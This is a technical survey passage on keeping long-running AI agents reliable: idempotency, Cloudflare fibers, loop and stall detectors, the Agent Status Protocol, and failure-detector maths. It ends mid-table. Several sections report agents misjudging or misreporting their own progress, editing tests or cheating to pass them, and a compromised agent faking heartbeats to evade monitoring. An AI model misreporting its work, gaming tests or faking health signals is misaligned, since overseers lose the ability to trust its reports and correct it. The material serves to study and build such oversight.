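*Agent Idempotency* (tianpan.co, 2026) warns that a service may delete its idempotency keys before a long workflow ends. If a supplier keeps keys for 24 hours and its system accepts an order at 6 pm on Friday but fails before replying, a retry at 9 am on Monday creates a second order. The operator could limit the total time for all attempts to 20 hours, then have the workflow ask a person to check the supplier's list of orders. Each order request also needs its own short time limit, because an abandoned attempt could still send the order later.

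tianpan.co also suggests a journal of completed operations, which the agent consults before each write. The journal prevents repeats of steps that it has recorded, but a crash between the supplier's acceptance and the journal entry still leaves the outcome unknown. The agent-side log in UndoBench had the same weakness. If the service supports neither keys nor a search for existing orders, the safer setting is a single attempt, followed by a check by a person.

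### Cloudflare's agents and fibers

Temporal's workers normally run until something goes wrong, whereas the cloud company Cloudflare routinely removes agents from memory and reloads them when they have something to do. According to Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, each agent loses its variables, running timers and open connections when it is removed, but keeps a small database.

Cloudflare's *Durable execution* gives three reasons for eviction:

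- The agent has had no incoming requests or open client connections for about 70 to 140 seconds.
- Cloudflare restarts the runtime or the operator updates the code, which happens once or twice a day at unpredictable times.
- A task started by an alarm has run for 15 minutes.

Under the first rule, a busy agent can count as idle. If a background agent waits four minutes for a model's reply, it receives no requests in that time, so Cloudflare may evict it and cut the connection to the model provider. To prevent this, the agent can turn on a keep-alive function, which sets off an alarm every 30 seconds and resets the inactivity timer. The function doesn't check whether the work is progressing, so if the model's reply never comes, the alarms can keep a stalled agent in memory until the next restart, perhaps a day later.

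Keep-alive does not prevent the other evictions. With one or two restarts a day, spread evenly, about 7 to 14 of every 1,000 ten-minute jobs would be interrupted. Cloudflare therefore offers fibers, which are tasks recorded in the agent's database. The runtime adds a row when a fiber starts and deletes it when the fiber ends, even with an error. If a row remains when the agent reloads, its task was interrupted, so the runtime can identify interrupted tasks without a timeout. A saved alarm reloads the agent if no request does.

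A fiber can save checkpoints in its row, each replacing the one before. After an interruption, the runtime passes the latest checkpoint to the programmer's recovery function, which may continue the task, restart it or tell the user that it failed. The runtime then deletes the row even if the recovery function fails, so the programmer has to catch errors in that function or lose the task.

Fibers leave more to the programmer than Temporal does. If Cloudflare evicts an agent after it finishes a search but before it saves a checkpoint, the agent repeats that search. The runtime also does not retry failed fibers. For long jobs with many steps, Cloudflare recommends its separate Workflows service, which retries each step.

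### Model replies that stop midway

Think, Cloudflare's framework for chat agents, has a watchdog for model replies that stop midway. Cloudflare's *Durable recovery* explains that when a stream stalls for longer than a set time, Think ends it, saves the text received so far and schedules a continuation. Think handles a stalled stream the same way as an eviction. The operator has to set a timeout long enough for models that are slow to produce their first word, or the watchdog will cut off replies that haven't stalled.

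If the provider has stored the complete reply, the programmer can have Think fetch it instead of calling the model again. Think also records when the interrupted turn began, so an agent can keep an old partial answer without continuing a conversation that the user has left.

Think has two main limits on recovery. It gives up after 10 attempts or 5 minutes without progress. Any progress resets both limits, so a long reply can survive any number of interruptions. Erlang's restart limits, by contrast, count crashes within a fixed period, regardless of any progress between them. When Think gives up, it shows the user a message and calls a function that can alert the operator.

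With the default five-minute limit, a ten-minute outage at the model provider ends the turn. But the limits reset each time a turn produces a little new text before failing. Think can also cap the total recovery work, but doesn't by default. An operator who pays for every call should set this cap or use Think's option to check spending before each attempt after the first.

An interruption can also leave a tool call without a result in the agent's record. Some providers reject such a record, and a model that reads it may repeat the call. By default, Think adds a result that marks the call as an error. This is harmless for a file search but may be wrong for an order, because the supplier could have accepted it before the interruption. A model that reads "error" may well order again. Programmers can replace this result, and for tools that place orders the replacement should say that the outcome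 is unknown and that the agent must check the supplier's list of orders before trying again.

### What a durable record does not solve

*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* cautions that a durable run can still be incorrect. The remaining problems it lists include outcomes the agent doesn't see, changes in the world while the agent waits, and changes to a running task's code. For example, the stock agent's supplier may raise the price after the order, ask a question or never answer.

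Replaying recorded results can make outdated information harder to notice. If the agent collected a quote on Monday and the manager approved it on Wednesday, a process that starts on Wednesday reads Monday's price from the record without asking the supplier again. The replay needs that price to reproduce the earlier decisions, but the supplier may no longer honour it. The workflow should request the price again, as a new step, just before it places the order. It also needs a timer for the supplier's reply, because the server monitors only its own workers and cannot detect that a supplier has stopped responding.

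Code changes can break runs already in progress because the new code has to match the old record. If an engineer adds a credit check before the ordering step while 200 runs are waiting for deliveries, a run that resumes on a new worker will call the credit check where its record contains an order. The runtime cannot match the two, so the run may stop even though nothing has crashed. The engineer can let existing runs finish on the old version or have the workflow skip the new check for runs that started before the change. With the first option, if a run waits three weeks for goods, the old version has to stay available for at least that long.

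## Detecting agents that keep running without progress

A durable workflow system retries steps that fail, but an agent can complete every step without making progress, as when a coding agent keeps applying the same patch. Such a loop passes every heartbeat and health check because each step finishes within its time limit and the harness is never busy for long. A workflow server would record each repetition as completed work.

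Measuring activity doesn't detect a looping agent either. Bernstein's *ProgressWatch*, a monitor for command-line coding agents, reports a stall when an agent's session log stops growing. A looping agent adds to its log at every step, so the monitor would not report a stall.

Some models repeat themselves often. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted how often agents made the same tool call with identical arguments for at least three turns in a row. One model did this in 12.4% of its samples, including one in which it typed "HEAD NORTH" three times. A separate test flagged consecutive reasoning steps whose wording overlapped by more than 75%. It caught a different model that wrote that it was giving up, then wrote the same thing again instead of stopping.

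### The stuck detector in OpenHands

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a detector that searches the record for repetition. OpenHands' *agent stuck detector* lists five patterns, which it looks for in everything since the user's last message:

| Pattern | Threshold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same action with the same result | 4 times | Agent keeps listing an unchanged folder |
| Same action ending in an error | 3 times | Agent keeps starting a program that is not installed |
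| Messages without a user's reply or any progress | 3 in a row | Agent keeps announcing that it will begin |
| Two action-result pairs in alternation | 6 cycles | Agent opens file A, then file B, then file A again |
| Errors because the record exceeds the model's input limit | No number given | Harness keeps failing to shorten the record |

The detector is on by default and can halt the run automatically. A programmer can also query it and respond differently, for example by giving the agent a new instruction.

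The detector ignores details that change every time, such as timestamps and event numbers. It treats two actions as the same only if the tool, the content and the agent's stated thought all match, so an agent that repeats a command but writes a different reason each time can escape detection. But comparing the stated thoughts also avoids some false alarms, because an agent may have a new reason to repeat a command.

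### Polling a build and rewording a command

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives a general rule based on hashes. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code, and equal data always give the same code. If h(a<sub>t</sub>) is the hash of the action at step t, the rule reports a loop when

h(a<sub>t</sub>) = h(a<sub>t−k</sub>) for some k from 1 to W.

With a window W of 10, the harness compares each action with the previous ten. Roitman also recommends capping the number of steps and checking whether the state has changed. The hash rule takes very little compute, but it can flag an agent that is making progress or miss one that is stuck.

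Repeated actions are an unreliable sign that an agent is stuck. An agent that starts a 20-minute software build and checks on it once a minute is working correctly, although it repeats the same action. An agent can also be stuck without repeating an action exactly. For example, its test command might fail, so it adds an option, then reorders the options, and gets the same error each time.

The table compares three rules on these cases. The third, from *Module loop_detector* in a software library, flags a tool that an agent calls three times in a row with the same arguments, or five times with different arguments but identical results. The OpenHands row covers the case where the agent's stated thought stays the same.

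| Rule | Build tool always answers "running" | Build tool reports the number of files compiled so far | Reworded command gives the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same action within 10 steps | False alarm at the 2nd check | False alarm at the 2nd check | Missed |
| OpenHands | False alarm at the 4th check | No alarm | Missed |
| *Module loop_detector* | False alarm at the 3rd check | False alarm at the 3rd check | Detected at the 5th attempt |

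Comparing results as well as actions can show when a repeated check has produced something new. *DeLoop* (2026) counts a step as a repeat only if both the tool call and its result have occurred before. In its example, an agent had to count clusters of servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times without marking the one it found as visited, so it kept getting the same coordinates.

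An operator can prevent the false alarm by having the build tool report something that changes only when the build advances, such as the number of compiled files. Adding the time of day would be a mistake, because the answers would differ even if the build had hung. A better solution is a tool that waits in the harness and returns when the build ends or a time limit expires, so that the agent makes one call instead of 20.

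Repetition is harder to detect when the agent rewords its actions. A rule that looks for identical results works only if they match exactly, and many test programs print their running time, so "1 failed in 0.31 s" and "1 failed in 0.29 s" have different hashes. Identical results can also raise a false alarm. An agent looking for a missing file may search five folders and get "not found" each time, but each search rules out one more place.

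OpenRouter's *doom loop detection*, part of a toolkit for building agents, lets programmers choose which of each tool's inputs to compare, so it can ignore a random value that the model generates for every call. OpenRouter acknowledges that the detector still misses repeated ideas that are worded differently.

*Stop Going in Circles* (2026) compares the agent's situation as well as its action across steps, so an agent can still repeat an action usefully after something has changed. The situation includes, for example, the agent's location, the objects it holds and the actions open to it. It excludes the step number and the history, because both change even in a loop. The method suits test environments with a small, well-defined state, but is harder to apply to a coding agent, whose state can include every file on the machine.

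### Responding to a detected loop

Ending a run limits the damage but may discard work that a hint to the model could have saved. OpenRouter offers five responses to repetition: recording it, telling the model about it, running a turn on a stronger model, blocking the call and ending the run. The programmer sets how many repetitions trigger each response. OpenRouter warns against blocking calls without also setting a limit that ends the run, because a model could keep requesting the blocked call forever.

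In *Stop Going in Circles*, a small decision model normally chooses the actions. If it proposes an action it has already taken twice in the same situation, a language model takes over for up to two actions.

*CANDID* (2026), a system for agents that operate a computer's screen, first runs a repetition check that takes little compute. If the check finds a pattern, the agent's own model uses the task, a screenshot and the recent steps to judge whether the agent is really stuck. If so, CANDID blocks the repeated action and prevents the agent from declaring the task done during recovery, since the agent could otherwise leave the loop that way. The second check is the weak point, because a model that has failed to detect its own loop may fail again when asked about it.

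Unlike a crash, a loop leaves the harness working, so the harness can close files and shut down rented machines before it ends the run, without input from the model.

### Step, time and spending limits

A step or time limit ends a run even if no detector recognises the loop. OpenHands allows 500 steps per run by default. LangGraph, a framework for building agents, allows 25, as Khan and Khan (2026) note in *The Cognitive Companion*. AutoControl's *Stuck-Loop Guard (Agent Loop Progress Detection)* points out that such limits cannot distinguish a productive loop from a stuck one. The limit has to be high enough for the longest useful run, and a stuck run can continue until it reaches that limit.

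Suppose, using invented figures, that each step adds 400 tokens (pieces of words) to an agent's record, and the harness sends the whole record to the model at every step, at $2 per million tokens. An agent that gets stuck at step 20 and continues to step 500 sends about 50 million tokens, which costs about $100. If a detector stops it at step 24, the run costs $0.24. Later steps cost more because the record is longer, so a limit of 250 steps would cut the cost to about $25.

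A spending limit controls the bill directly if the harness checks it before every model call. But it does not limit what the tools do, and an agent can send thousands of emails with one cheap call. A time limit also ends stalled runs, but it has to allow for legitimate waits, such as the stock agent's three-week wait for a delivery.

A limit can stop a loop only if its count rises each time the loop repeats. Suppose a writing agent may take ten turns per draft, and a reviewing program sends each draft back until a second model approves it. Every new draft resets the count, so the agent can keep writing drafts forever if the second model never approves one. A limit at a higher level can fail too. If a workflow may take 25 steps and its third step loops forever, the count stays at three and never reaches the limit.

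### Endless loops in published agent code

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched for loops without an effective limit in 6,549 agent projects on GitHub, all written in Python with any of eight common frameworks. Their analyser reads a project's code without running it:

1. It translates the code into a list of facts about loops, model calls, tool calls, growing message lists and limits. This step uses a description of each framework, because a framework can repeat steps without a visible loop in the project's own code.
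2. It connects the facts in a graph and finds the cycles, which are paths that lead back to where they started.
3. It keeps cycles that the agent can reach and that repeatedly call models or tools, or make the stored record grow.
4. It discards cycles that a limit covers. An exit that depends on the model's answer does not count as a limit.
5. A language model, GPT-5.5, reviews the remaining candidates and removes those that look harmless.

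Hou and colleagues illustrate the problem with bisheng, an open-source project. One of its functions handles requests to models from the company Moonshot:

1. The function sends a list of messages to the model.
2. It reads the reason that the model's reply ended. If the reason is a tool call, the function continues. If the model has finished its answer, the function returns it.
3. If the model has requested a web search, the function adds the request and a tool message to the list.
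4. It sends the longer list to the model, and the cycle starts again.

The function sets no limit on the number of rounds or the time they take, so the loop ends only when the model stops requesting tools. Each search makes the list longer and the next call more expensive. If the model requests any other tool, the function adds nothing and sends the same list again, so the model may well repeat its request. Because the loop is inside the code for calling the model, a framework that counts the agent's turns would probably count all these rounds as one model call.

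The first four stages left 340 candidates in 264 projects, and GPT-5.5 reduced them to 74 reports. Manual review confirmed 68 of these as failures, in 47 projects, so 91.9% of the analyser's reports were correct (its precision). The other six were false alarms, raised because the analyser failed to recognise limits such as a default of three iterations.

The most common failures were retries without a limit (17), followed by repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents (14). For example, when the model returns an empty reply, an assistant published by NVIDIA adds a request for "a real output" and calls the model again, with no limit on attempts. A failure counts as confirmed if the code permits an endless loop, even if no one has observed one.

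### Why precision does not count the missed loops

The analyser's precision of 91.9% depends only on the failures it reported, so it doesn't measure how many the analyser missed. If the 6,549 projects contained 80 such failures, the analyser found 85% of them, but if they contained 680, it found only 10%.

To look for failures the analyser had missed, Hou and colleagues ran a coding agent on the 264 projects where the analyser had found a candidate, and separately had GPT-5.5 read those projects' files one at a time. They checked 239 places that only these methods had flagged and found seven real failures. This suggests that the analyser found 68 of the 75 real failures, or about 91%. But they did not run this comparison on the other 6,285 projects, and the coding agent ran out of time or hit an error in 75 of the 264.

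The final stage's results also vary. In three runs on the same 340 candidates, GPT-5.5 kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures. The 47 affected projects are about 0.7% of the total, a figure best read as a minimum.

The study also excludes failures that are not visible in the code. For example, it would not count an OpenHands agent that applies the same useless patch until it reaches the 500-step limit, because the loop has a limit.

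### Monitors that read the model's reasoning

Khan and Khan built two monitors to detect when an agent's reasoning goes in circles, drifts off the subject or gets stuck. When a monitor detects one of these problems, it adds a hint to the agent's record. They tested both monitors mainly on Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model.

After every second step, the first monitor prompts the same model to assess the last three steps. This took about 11% of the total running time. The second monitor reads activations, the numbers that a model computes internally while it produces text. It averages the activations from one layer over the last ten tokens, and a simple classifier converts the average into a probability that the reasoning has deteriorated. This needs no extra model call, and Khan and Khan measured no added running time. However, it requires the model's activations, which companies that sell access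 to their models usually do not provide.

The main experiment used six written tasks, including the liar paradox, a startup design and a choice of database. Khan and Khan ran each task three times without a monitor and three times with each monitor, for 54 runs of six steps each. They reported the change in quality as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the results. By their convention, 0.2 is a small effect and above 0.8 is large. The average effect was +0.05 for the first monitor and +0.47 for the activation monitor. But the activation monitor's effects on individual tasks ranged from −0.82 to +2.04, and on three of the six tasks neither monitor improved the score.

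In an early test on the liar paradox, the first monitor reduced repetition by 52%, but it had almost no average effect on repetition in the main experiment. In a third experiment, with two even smaller models, the monitor's hints did not improve quality on any task.

Several weaknesses make these results hard to interpret:

- Gemma graded its own answers in the main experiment.
- The classifier's best result comes from only 35 steps, ten of which the first monitor had labelled as deteriorated. Its score of 0.84 means that it ranked a deteriorated step above a healthy one about 84% of the time. This measures agreement with the first monitor, which may itself have been wrong.
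- For the main experiment, the training data included just three deteriorated steps, too few to calculate a valid score. The training tasks also overlapped with the test tasks.
- Some monitored runs did as well as or better than the unmonitored ones even though the monitor never intervened. Random variation may therefore explain part of the improvement.

Khan and Khan recommend using the monitors only on tasks that are open-ended or prone to loops. They report that the activation monitor had an average effect of 0.00 on the two structured tasks, but their results for those tasks were 0.00 and +0.73, which average about +0.37. The experiments show that reading activations need not take much compute, but they provide little evidence that it reliably detects loops.

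### When the agent misjudges its own progress

An agent can also fail to make progress while doing something new at every step. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a website's sign-up pages to attract more sign-ups. A separate program, which the agent could not access, simulated the visitors and calculated the number of sign-ups from four features: a clear button, page size, the number of steps and text length.

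Park and Choi compared three evaluators for deciding whether to keep each change the agent made: the agent's own claim, a stronger model's verdict and the simulated number of sign-ups. The stronger model could read the files, the change and its own earlier verdicts, but not the number of sign-ups. They used each evaluator in three runs of six changes, for a total of 54 changes. They do not name either model.

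| Evaluator | Changes kept per run | Kept changes that did not help | Helpful changes rejected | Final sign-ups (33 at the start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own claim | 6.0 | 56% | 0% | 77 |
| Stronger model | 3.0 | 44% | 38% | 87 |
| Simulated sign-ups | 2.7 | 0%, by design | 0% | 113 |

The agent claimed that all 54 changes were improvements, but 56% left sign-ups unchanged or reduced them. In one run, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The agent then added praise from users, an email field and a testimonial, and sign-ups fell to 91. A repetition detector would probably have missed this, because each change was different.

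The stronger model also made many mistakes, because it could judge whether a change looked sensible but not how visitors would respond. Park and Choi tested this explanation with a second task, in which success meant meeting five requirements visible in the files, such as having an email field. The stronger model made no errors on this task. The agent's own claims were still unreliable, since half of the changes kept because of them achieved nothing.

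The experiment is a small pilot with one agent model and only three runs per evaluator. Park and Choi chose how the simulated visitors respond to each feature, and the size of the gap depends on those choices. Real sign-ups arrive later and vary by chance, so a rule that keeps only measured improvements could reject good changes. Park and Choi also changed their definition of an error after drafting the plan. The original definition counted only changes with exactly zero effect, and under it no evaluator made an error on the main task. The new definition is more sensible because it includes harmful changes, but a new experiment should test it. Park and Choi did not test whether the benefit of an external check justifies its cost.

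Park and Choi also describe an agent that worked on a real web service for about six weeks and judged its own progress. It accepted all 57 work cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or flat. This is a single case without a comparison, but it is consistent with the pilot.

### Tests as evidence of progress

Tests are the obvious external evidence of a coding agent's progress. An ordinary program runs them, and the result depends on the code rather than on the agent's description of it. If the agent reports fixing a fault but the test still fails, the harness can reject the claim without using another model to check it.

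Passing tests can still be misleading, because an agent may change a test or write code that handles only the cases in it. Park and Choi cite SpecBench, a benchmark that compares agents' results on visible and hidden tests. The gap between the two results grows steeply as tasks get longer, so visible tests are least reliable for long unattended runs. An operator can reduce the problem by keeping some tests where the agent cannot read or change them.

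A model that reads the agent's record can also help. Park and Choi cite another benchmark, EvilGenie, where such a model was highly effective at detecting cheating on coding tasks and hidden tests added little. This fits their own result that a separate model judges well when it can see the relevant evidence, but it does not support relying on the agent's own verdict.

External measures can also be too narrow. When the agent in Park and Choi's experiment removed an email verification step, sign-ups rose, so the external check counted the change as an improvement. The stronger model rejected the change because it would let in unverified users, which was arguably the better judgement.

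Tests are less useful for deciding when to stop a run, because good work does not always increase the number that pass. An agent that reorganises a large program may break 40 tests and need an hour to make them pass again. A rule that ends the run after ten steps without a newly passing test would discard this work. The harness could instead halt a run when the agent repeats itself and the test results do not improve. If the results stop improving but the agent is not repeating itself, the harness could alert a person. It should accept the task as finished only after the hidden tests pass. Similarly, a progress counter is more reliable if an external check raises it than if the agent does.

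## Progress counters in the Agent Status Protocol

A harness usually tracks when its agent last finished a step, but an outside watcher can use this information only if the harness sends it. The Agent Status Protocol (ASP), a proposed common format for agents' status reports, therefore adds a progress counter to the heartbeat. The reports contain states and numbers but no prompts or model replies, so the watcher, unlike most repetition detectors, doesn't need access to the text of the run.

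Gosmar and colleagues published version 0.1 of the Agent Status Protocol on 16 October 2026 as a proposal for discussion. No standards body has reviewed or endorsed it. They report no evaluation and list a reference implementation, conformance tests and trials by independent users as future work. So it is unknown how often the protocol's rules would miss a stalled agent or raise a false alarm.

### Unreachable and stalled agents

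Under ASP, each agent sends its reports to a status server, which passes every change on to dashboards, supervisors and other observers. When an agent registers, it declares a heartbeat interval of between 1 and 300 seconds. If the server receives nothing from the agent for 2.5 intervals, it marks the agent "unreachable". This limit allows for one lost heartbeat and a delay of almost half an interval in the next. An operator may change the multiplier, but not to less than 2. Any later message from the agent clears the "unreachable" status.

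The rules on progress are optional. An agent that uses them declares a stall time at registration and includes its counter in every heartbeat. It must raise the counter whenever it completes a step, such as a model call, a tool call or a message. If the counter does not change for the stall time while at least one task has the state "working" or "retrying", the server marks the agent "stalled". The first heartbeat with a higher count clears the "stalled" mark.

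Tasks do not count toward a stall while they are queued or waiting for approval, user input or another agent. The stock agent could wait two days for its manager without raising an alarm if its harness reports the wait. If the harness left the task as "working", the server would mark the agent as stalled.

ASP recommends sending heartbeats from the agent's main work loop, so that they stop if the loop hangs. But with a 10-second interval, a harness that blocks on a four-minute call would become "unreachable" after 25 seconds. The harness can avoid this by running the call in the background and returning to its loop, but its heartbeats then no longer show whether the call has hung. Detecting a hung call then requires the progress counter or a time limit on the call.

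### A crash, a hung loop and a video job

Suppose an agent sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and declares a stall time of 300 seconds. At 0 seconds it reports that its counter has just reached 42. Three seconds later, one of four things happens: its process crashes, its main loop hangs, its main loop hangs while a separate thread keeps sending heartbeats, or it starts a video job that takes almost 12 minutes.

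| Time | Crash | Hang, heartbeats from the main loop | Hang, heartbeats from a separate thread | Video job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | No heartbeat | No heartbeat | Heartbeat, counter at 42 | Heartbeat, counter at 42 |
| 25 s | Unreachable | Unreachable | No alarm | No alarm |
| 300 s | Unreachable | Unreachable | Stalled | Stalled (false alarm) |
| 720 s | Unreachable | Unreachable | Stalled | Heartbeat, counter at 43, alarm cleared |

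The server detects the crash 22 seconds after it happens. The delay would be 25 seconds for a crash just after a heartbeat and 15 seconds for one just before the next was due.

At 300 seconds, the hung agent and the agent making a video have sent the server the same counter values. An agent may add a short code to its heartbeats, such as "media-generation", to explain a long wait to observers. The code does not affect the verdict, and a separate thread could keep sending it after the job hangs. If the video tool reports each finished scene and the harness counts each one as a step, the counter keeps rising, which prevents the false alarm.

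When an agent goes silent, the server may send one request to a web address the agent gave at registration. Gosmar and colleagues take an answer as a sign that the fault lies in the reporting rather than the agent. But a separate thread may have answered, so the agent could still be stalled.

### Whose report prevails

A supervisor on the agent's machine can detect a crash immediately, and another agent may notice that its calls go unanswered. ASP accepts such reports from components with the right credentials and gives them different weight:

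| Source | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Status server | Agent is unreachable | Replaces the agent's own report until the agent sends a message |
| Supervisor | Process has crashed | Replaces the agent's own report until the agent sends a message |
| Another agent | Calls have timed out | Appears beside the agent's own report |
| Guardrail (a program that screens the agent's output) | Agent may be following an attacker's instructions | Stays until a guardrail or an operator clears it |
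| Operator | Agent is in quarantine | Stays until an operator clears it |

Giving peers less weight is sensible because a caller with a broken network connection would report every agent it called as unresponsive. Gosmar and colleagues leave open whether several independent peers should be able to change an agent's recorded health.

The rule for supervisors has a small gap. A heartbeat sent just before the agent crashed could reach the server after the supervisor's report. The server would treat it as a new message and show the crashed agent as running until the next timeout. Comparing the heartbeat's send time with the crash time would prevent this if the clocks agree, but the draft does not require it.

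The server only labels agents and notifies observers. A supervisor or a person still has to make sure that the old copy of a stalled agent has stopped, and then restart the agent.

### A counter that rises without useful work

The counter does not detect a coding agent that keeps applying the same patch. Each round includes at least one model call and one tool call, so the counter rises by at least two and the server treats the task as progressing steadily. If the agent has declared a maximum duration for the task, the server may eventually mark it as timed out.

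An agent may also work on several tasks that all share its counter. If one task hangs while another completes a step every 20 seconds, the counter keeps rising and the server never reports a stall. A spacecraft watchdog that only one task resets has the same weakness. Engineers solve this by giving each task a separate flag. In ASP, only the optional maximum duration applies to tasks individually.

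*Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a stricter counter for agents that do scientific research. It counts the turns since the agent last changed its files or a whiteboard it shares with other agents, so writing fluent text is not enough to reset it. The system sends a warning after every 15 turns without such a change but never ends the run for this reason, because an agent may legitimately spend many turns reading or waiting for a long job. It ends a run only after six identical responses that changed nothing.

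This counter would detect an agent that reapplies a patch its files already contain, but it would miss one that adds a line to its notes every turn. It also cannot replace a timeout, because it counts turns and a hung agent takes no more of them.

### Agents that report falsely

A model can misreport its progress even when no attacker is involved. Wang, Wang and Wu tested this in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), using a benchmark in which agents help simulated customers of a telephone company. They told each agent to end every message with a tag for the stage of its task, and compared the tags with the true state of the simulation. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the right tag at least 90% of the time before they had changed anything and at least 87% of the time after the task was complete. In between, they were right only 6% to 12% of the time, mostly because they named a stage they had already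 passed.

GPT-6 Astra had the opposite weakness. Once Wang and colleagues had stripped the extra formatting around its tags, its reports were right every time in the middle of a task but only 48% of the time at the end. They conclude that a program should not rely on the model's reports alone to decide whether to continue a task. In ASP, the harness should therefore raise the counter itself when a call returns, without asking the model how far it has got.

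A compromised agent is harder to detect because an attacker who controls the code that sends the heartbeats can make it report good health and a rising counter indefinitely. Gosmar and colleagues acknowledge that no liveness mechanism can detect this by itself. ASP limits the damage by showing other components' reports beside the agent's own and by not letting the agent clear a quarantine.

An operator may also revoke the agent's reporting credential. The server then rejects the agent's messages and soon marks it unreachable, but the agent can keep running and using its tools. Stopping it requires revoking its other keys or ending its process. False heartbeats are less likely if the harness runs outside the agent's sandbox and keeps the reporting credential outside it too, because code the model runs in the sandbox then cannot send them.

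### Watching the log instead

ProgressWatch, Bernstein's log monitor, needs no heartbeats or counter from the agent. By default, it reports a stall when the log hasn't changed for 120 seconds, and after 300 seconds it signals the program that runs the agents to kill the stalled agent. Checks run every 30 seconds, so either step can come up to 30 seconds late.

A log that the main loop writes does not grow while the loop is hung, so a separate heartbeat thread cannot hide the hang. However, a log that has stopped growing does not show why it stopped. Unless its tool wrote to the log, the video job would trigger an alert after two minutes and be dead after five and a half at the latest. ASP's server would only label it as stalled. The documentation also mentions no exception for an agent that is waiting for a person.

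Log watching depends on the format and location of each agent's log, and ProgressWatch so far supports only Claude Code. For other agents, including Codex and Gemini, Bernstein detects only that the process has ended. A missing log counts as one that has not grown, so an agent that hangs before it creates its log still triggers an alert.

### Suspicion on a scale

In both systems, the operator chooses how long a working agent may go without progress. An accrual failure detector estimates that time from past delays. It outputs a level of suspicion that rises with the length of the silence, and each program that uses it has its own threshold for acting.

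*The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector* (Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a master program that hands out jobs to workers. At a low level of suspicion, the master stops sending new jobs to the silent worker. At a medium level, it gives the worker's unfinished jobs to others. At a high level, it removes the worker from its list and releases its resources. The first response takes little effort and is easy to reverse, so a false alarm at the low level does little harm.

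Their detector keeps a record of recent gaps between heartbeats, typically the last 1,000. It fits a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, to the mean and variance of these gaps. From the curve it computes the chance that the next heartbeat would be at least this late if the sender were working. The same idea applies to an agent's steps. If S(t) is the chance that a healthy step lasts longer than t, the suspicion after t seconds is

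φ(t) = −log<sub>10</sub> S(t).

A suspicion of 1 means that one in 10 healthy steps lasts this long, 2 means one in 100, and 3 means one in 1,000.

Hayashibara and colleagues tested the detector for a week with heartbeats sent from Switzerland to Japan about ten times a second. The network lost 0.4% of the 5.8 million heartbeats, and the longest run of consecutive losses lasted about two minutes. The detector performed about as well as the method of Chen, Toueg and Aguilera. But the results suggest that the normal curve was a poor fit, because single losses raised false alarms even at thresholds of 8 and above. On the detector's scale, a suspicion of 8 should occur once in 100 million heartbeats.

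Software still uses the normal curve. Apache Pekko's *PhiAccrualFailureDetector*, part of a toolkit for distributed programs, computes φ in the same way.

### A normal curve applied to agent steps

Most of an agent's steps are short and a few are very long, so a lognormal distribution models their durations better than a normal one. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the quantity is normally distributed, so a step is as likely to take more than ten times the median as less than a tenth of it.

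Suppose an agent's step durations are lognormal, with a median of 10 seconds and a standard deviation of their natural logarithms, σ, of 1. Their mean is then 10 × e<sup>0.5</sup> ≈ 16.5 seconds and their standard deviation about 21.6 seconds. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would give 22% of steps negative durations. It would also put the limit that one healthy step in 1,000 exceeds at 16.5 + 3.09 × 21.6 ≈ 83 seconds, but 1.7% of healthy steps take longer than that, 17 times the intended share. The correct limit is 10 × e<sup>3.09</sup> ≈ 220 seconds.

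The risk of a wrongful kill grows with the number of steps in a run. If a watcher kills any step that lasts 83 seconds, only about 18% of healthy 100-step runs finish without a wrongful kill. With a limit of 220 seconds, about 90% do.

The suspicion level is also not the chance that the agent has stalled. That depends on how common stalls are. If a fraction p of steps stall, and a stalled step never finishes, then

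P(stalled | silent for t) = p / (p + (1 − p)S(t)).

The last column of the table uses p = 1%:

| Silence | Healthy steps still running | φ from the lognormal curve | φ from the normal curve | Chance of a stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 14% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 7% |
| 60 s | 3.7% | 1.4 | 1.7 | 22% |
| 83 s | 1.7% | 1.8 | 3.0 | 37% |
| 120 s | 0.65% | 2.2 | 6.1 | 61% |
| 220 s | 0.1% | 3.0 | 20.6 | 91% |

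A watcher that relied on the normal curve would calculate a 91% chance that a step still running at 83 seconds had stalled. The true chance is 37%, so most of the steps it killed at that point would have been healthy.

A rate of 1% per step is high for a long run, since 63% of 100-step runs would stall. If one step in 1,000 stalls, the chance that a step silent for 220 seconds has stalled falls to 50%, and the watcher has to wait about 410 seconds to be 91% sure. The operator can estimate the stall rate p from past runs, but only after finding out which silent steps had really stalled.

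### What waiting and killing cost

The operator also has to weigh the cost of waiting against the cost of killing a healthy step. Let w be the cost of each second that a stall goes undetected, K the cost of a wrongful kill, and T the time limit. If a stalled step hangs as soon as it starts, the expected cost per step is

p w T + (1 − p) S(T) K.

Raising T by a second adds p × w to the cost of stalls, but it saves the healthy steps that would finish within that second. The best limit is where the two balance:

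p w = (1 − p) f(T) K,

where f(T) is the fraction of healthy steps that finish per second at time T. With the same lognormal steps and p = 1%, the best limits are as follows:

| A wrongful kill costs as much as a stall of | Best time limit | Healthy steps killed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 116 s | 0.7% |
| 10 minutes | 215 s | 0.1% |
| 100 minutes | 365 s | 0.02% |

Counting a wrongful kill as 100 times worse only triples the best limit, because so few healthy steps last that long. In the middle case, the best limit would lose the equivalent of about 3 seconds of stall per step. A limit of 300 seconds would lose only slightly more, while a limit of 83 seconds would lose about 11, so it is safer to set the limit somewhat too long than too short.

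The calculation assumes that a killed step has a fresh chance of finishing in time when retried. This is false for a software test that always takes 400 seconds, which a watcher with a 365-second limit would kill at every attempt. Doubling the limit after each kill solves this. For an agent that may have just placed an order, K can be so large that silence alone should trigger only an alert.

### How long real steps take

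Measurements from 2026 show that model calls and tool calls need very different limits. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their own work:

| | Median | 90% finish within | 99% finish within |
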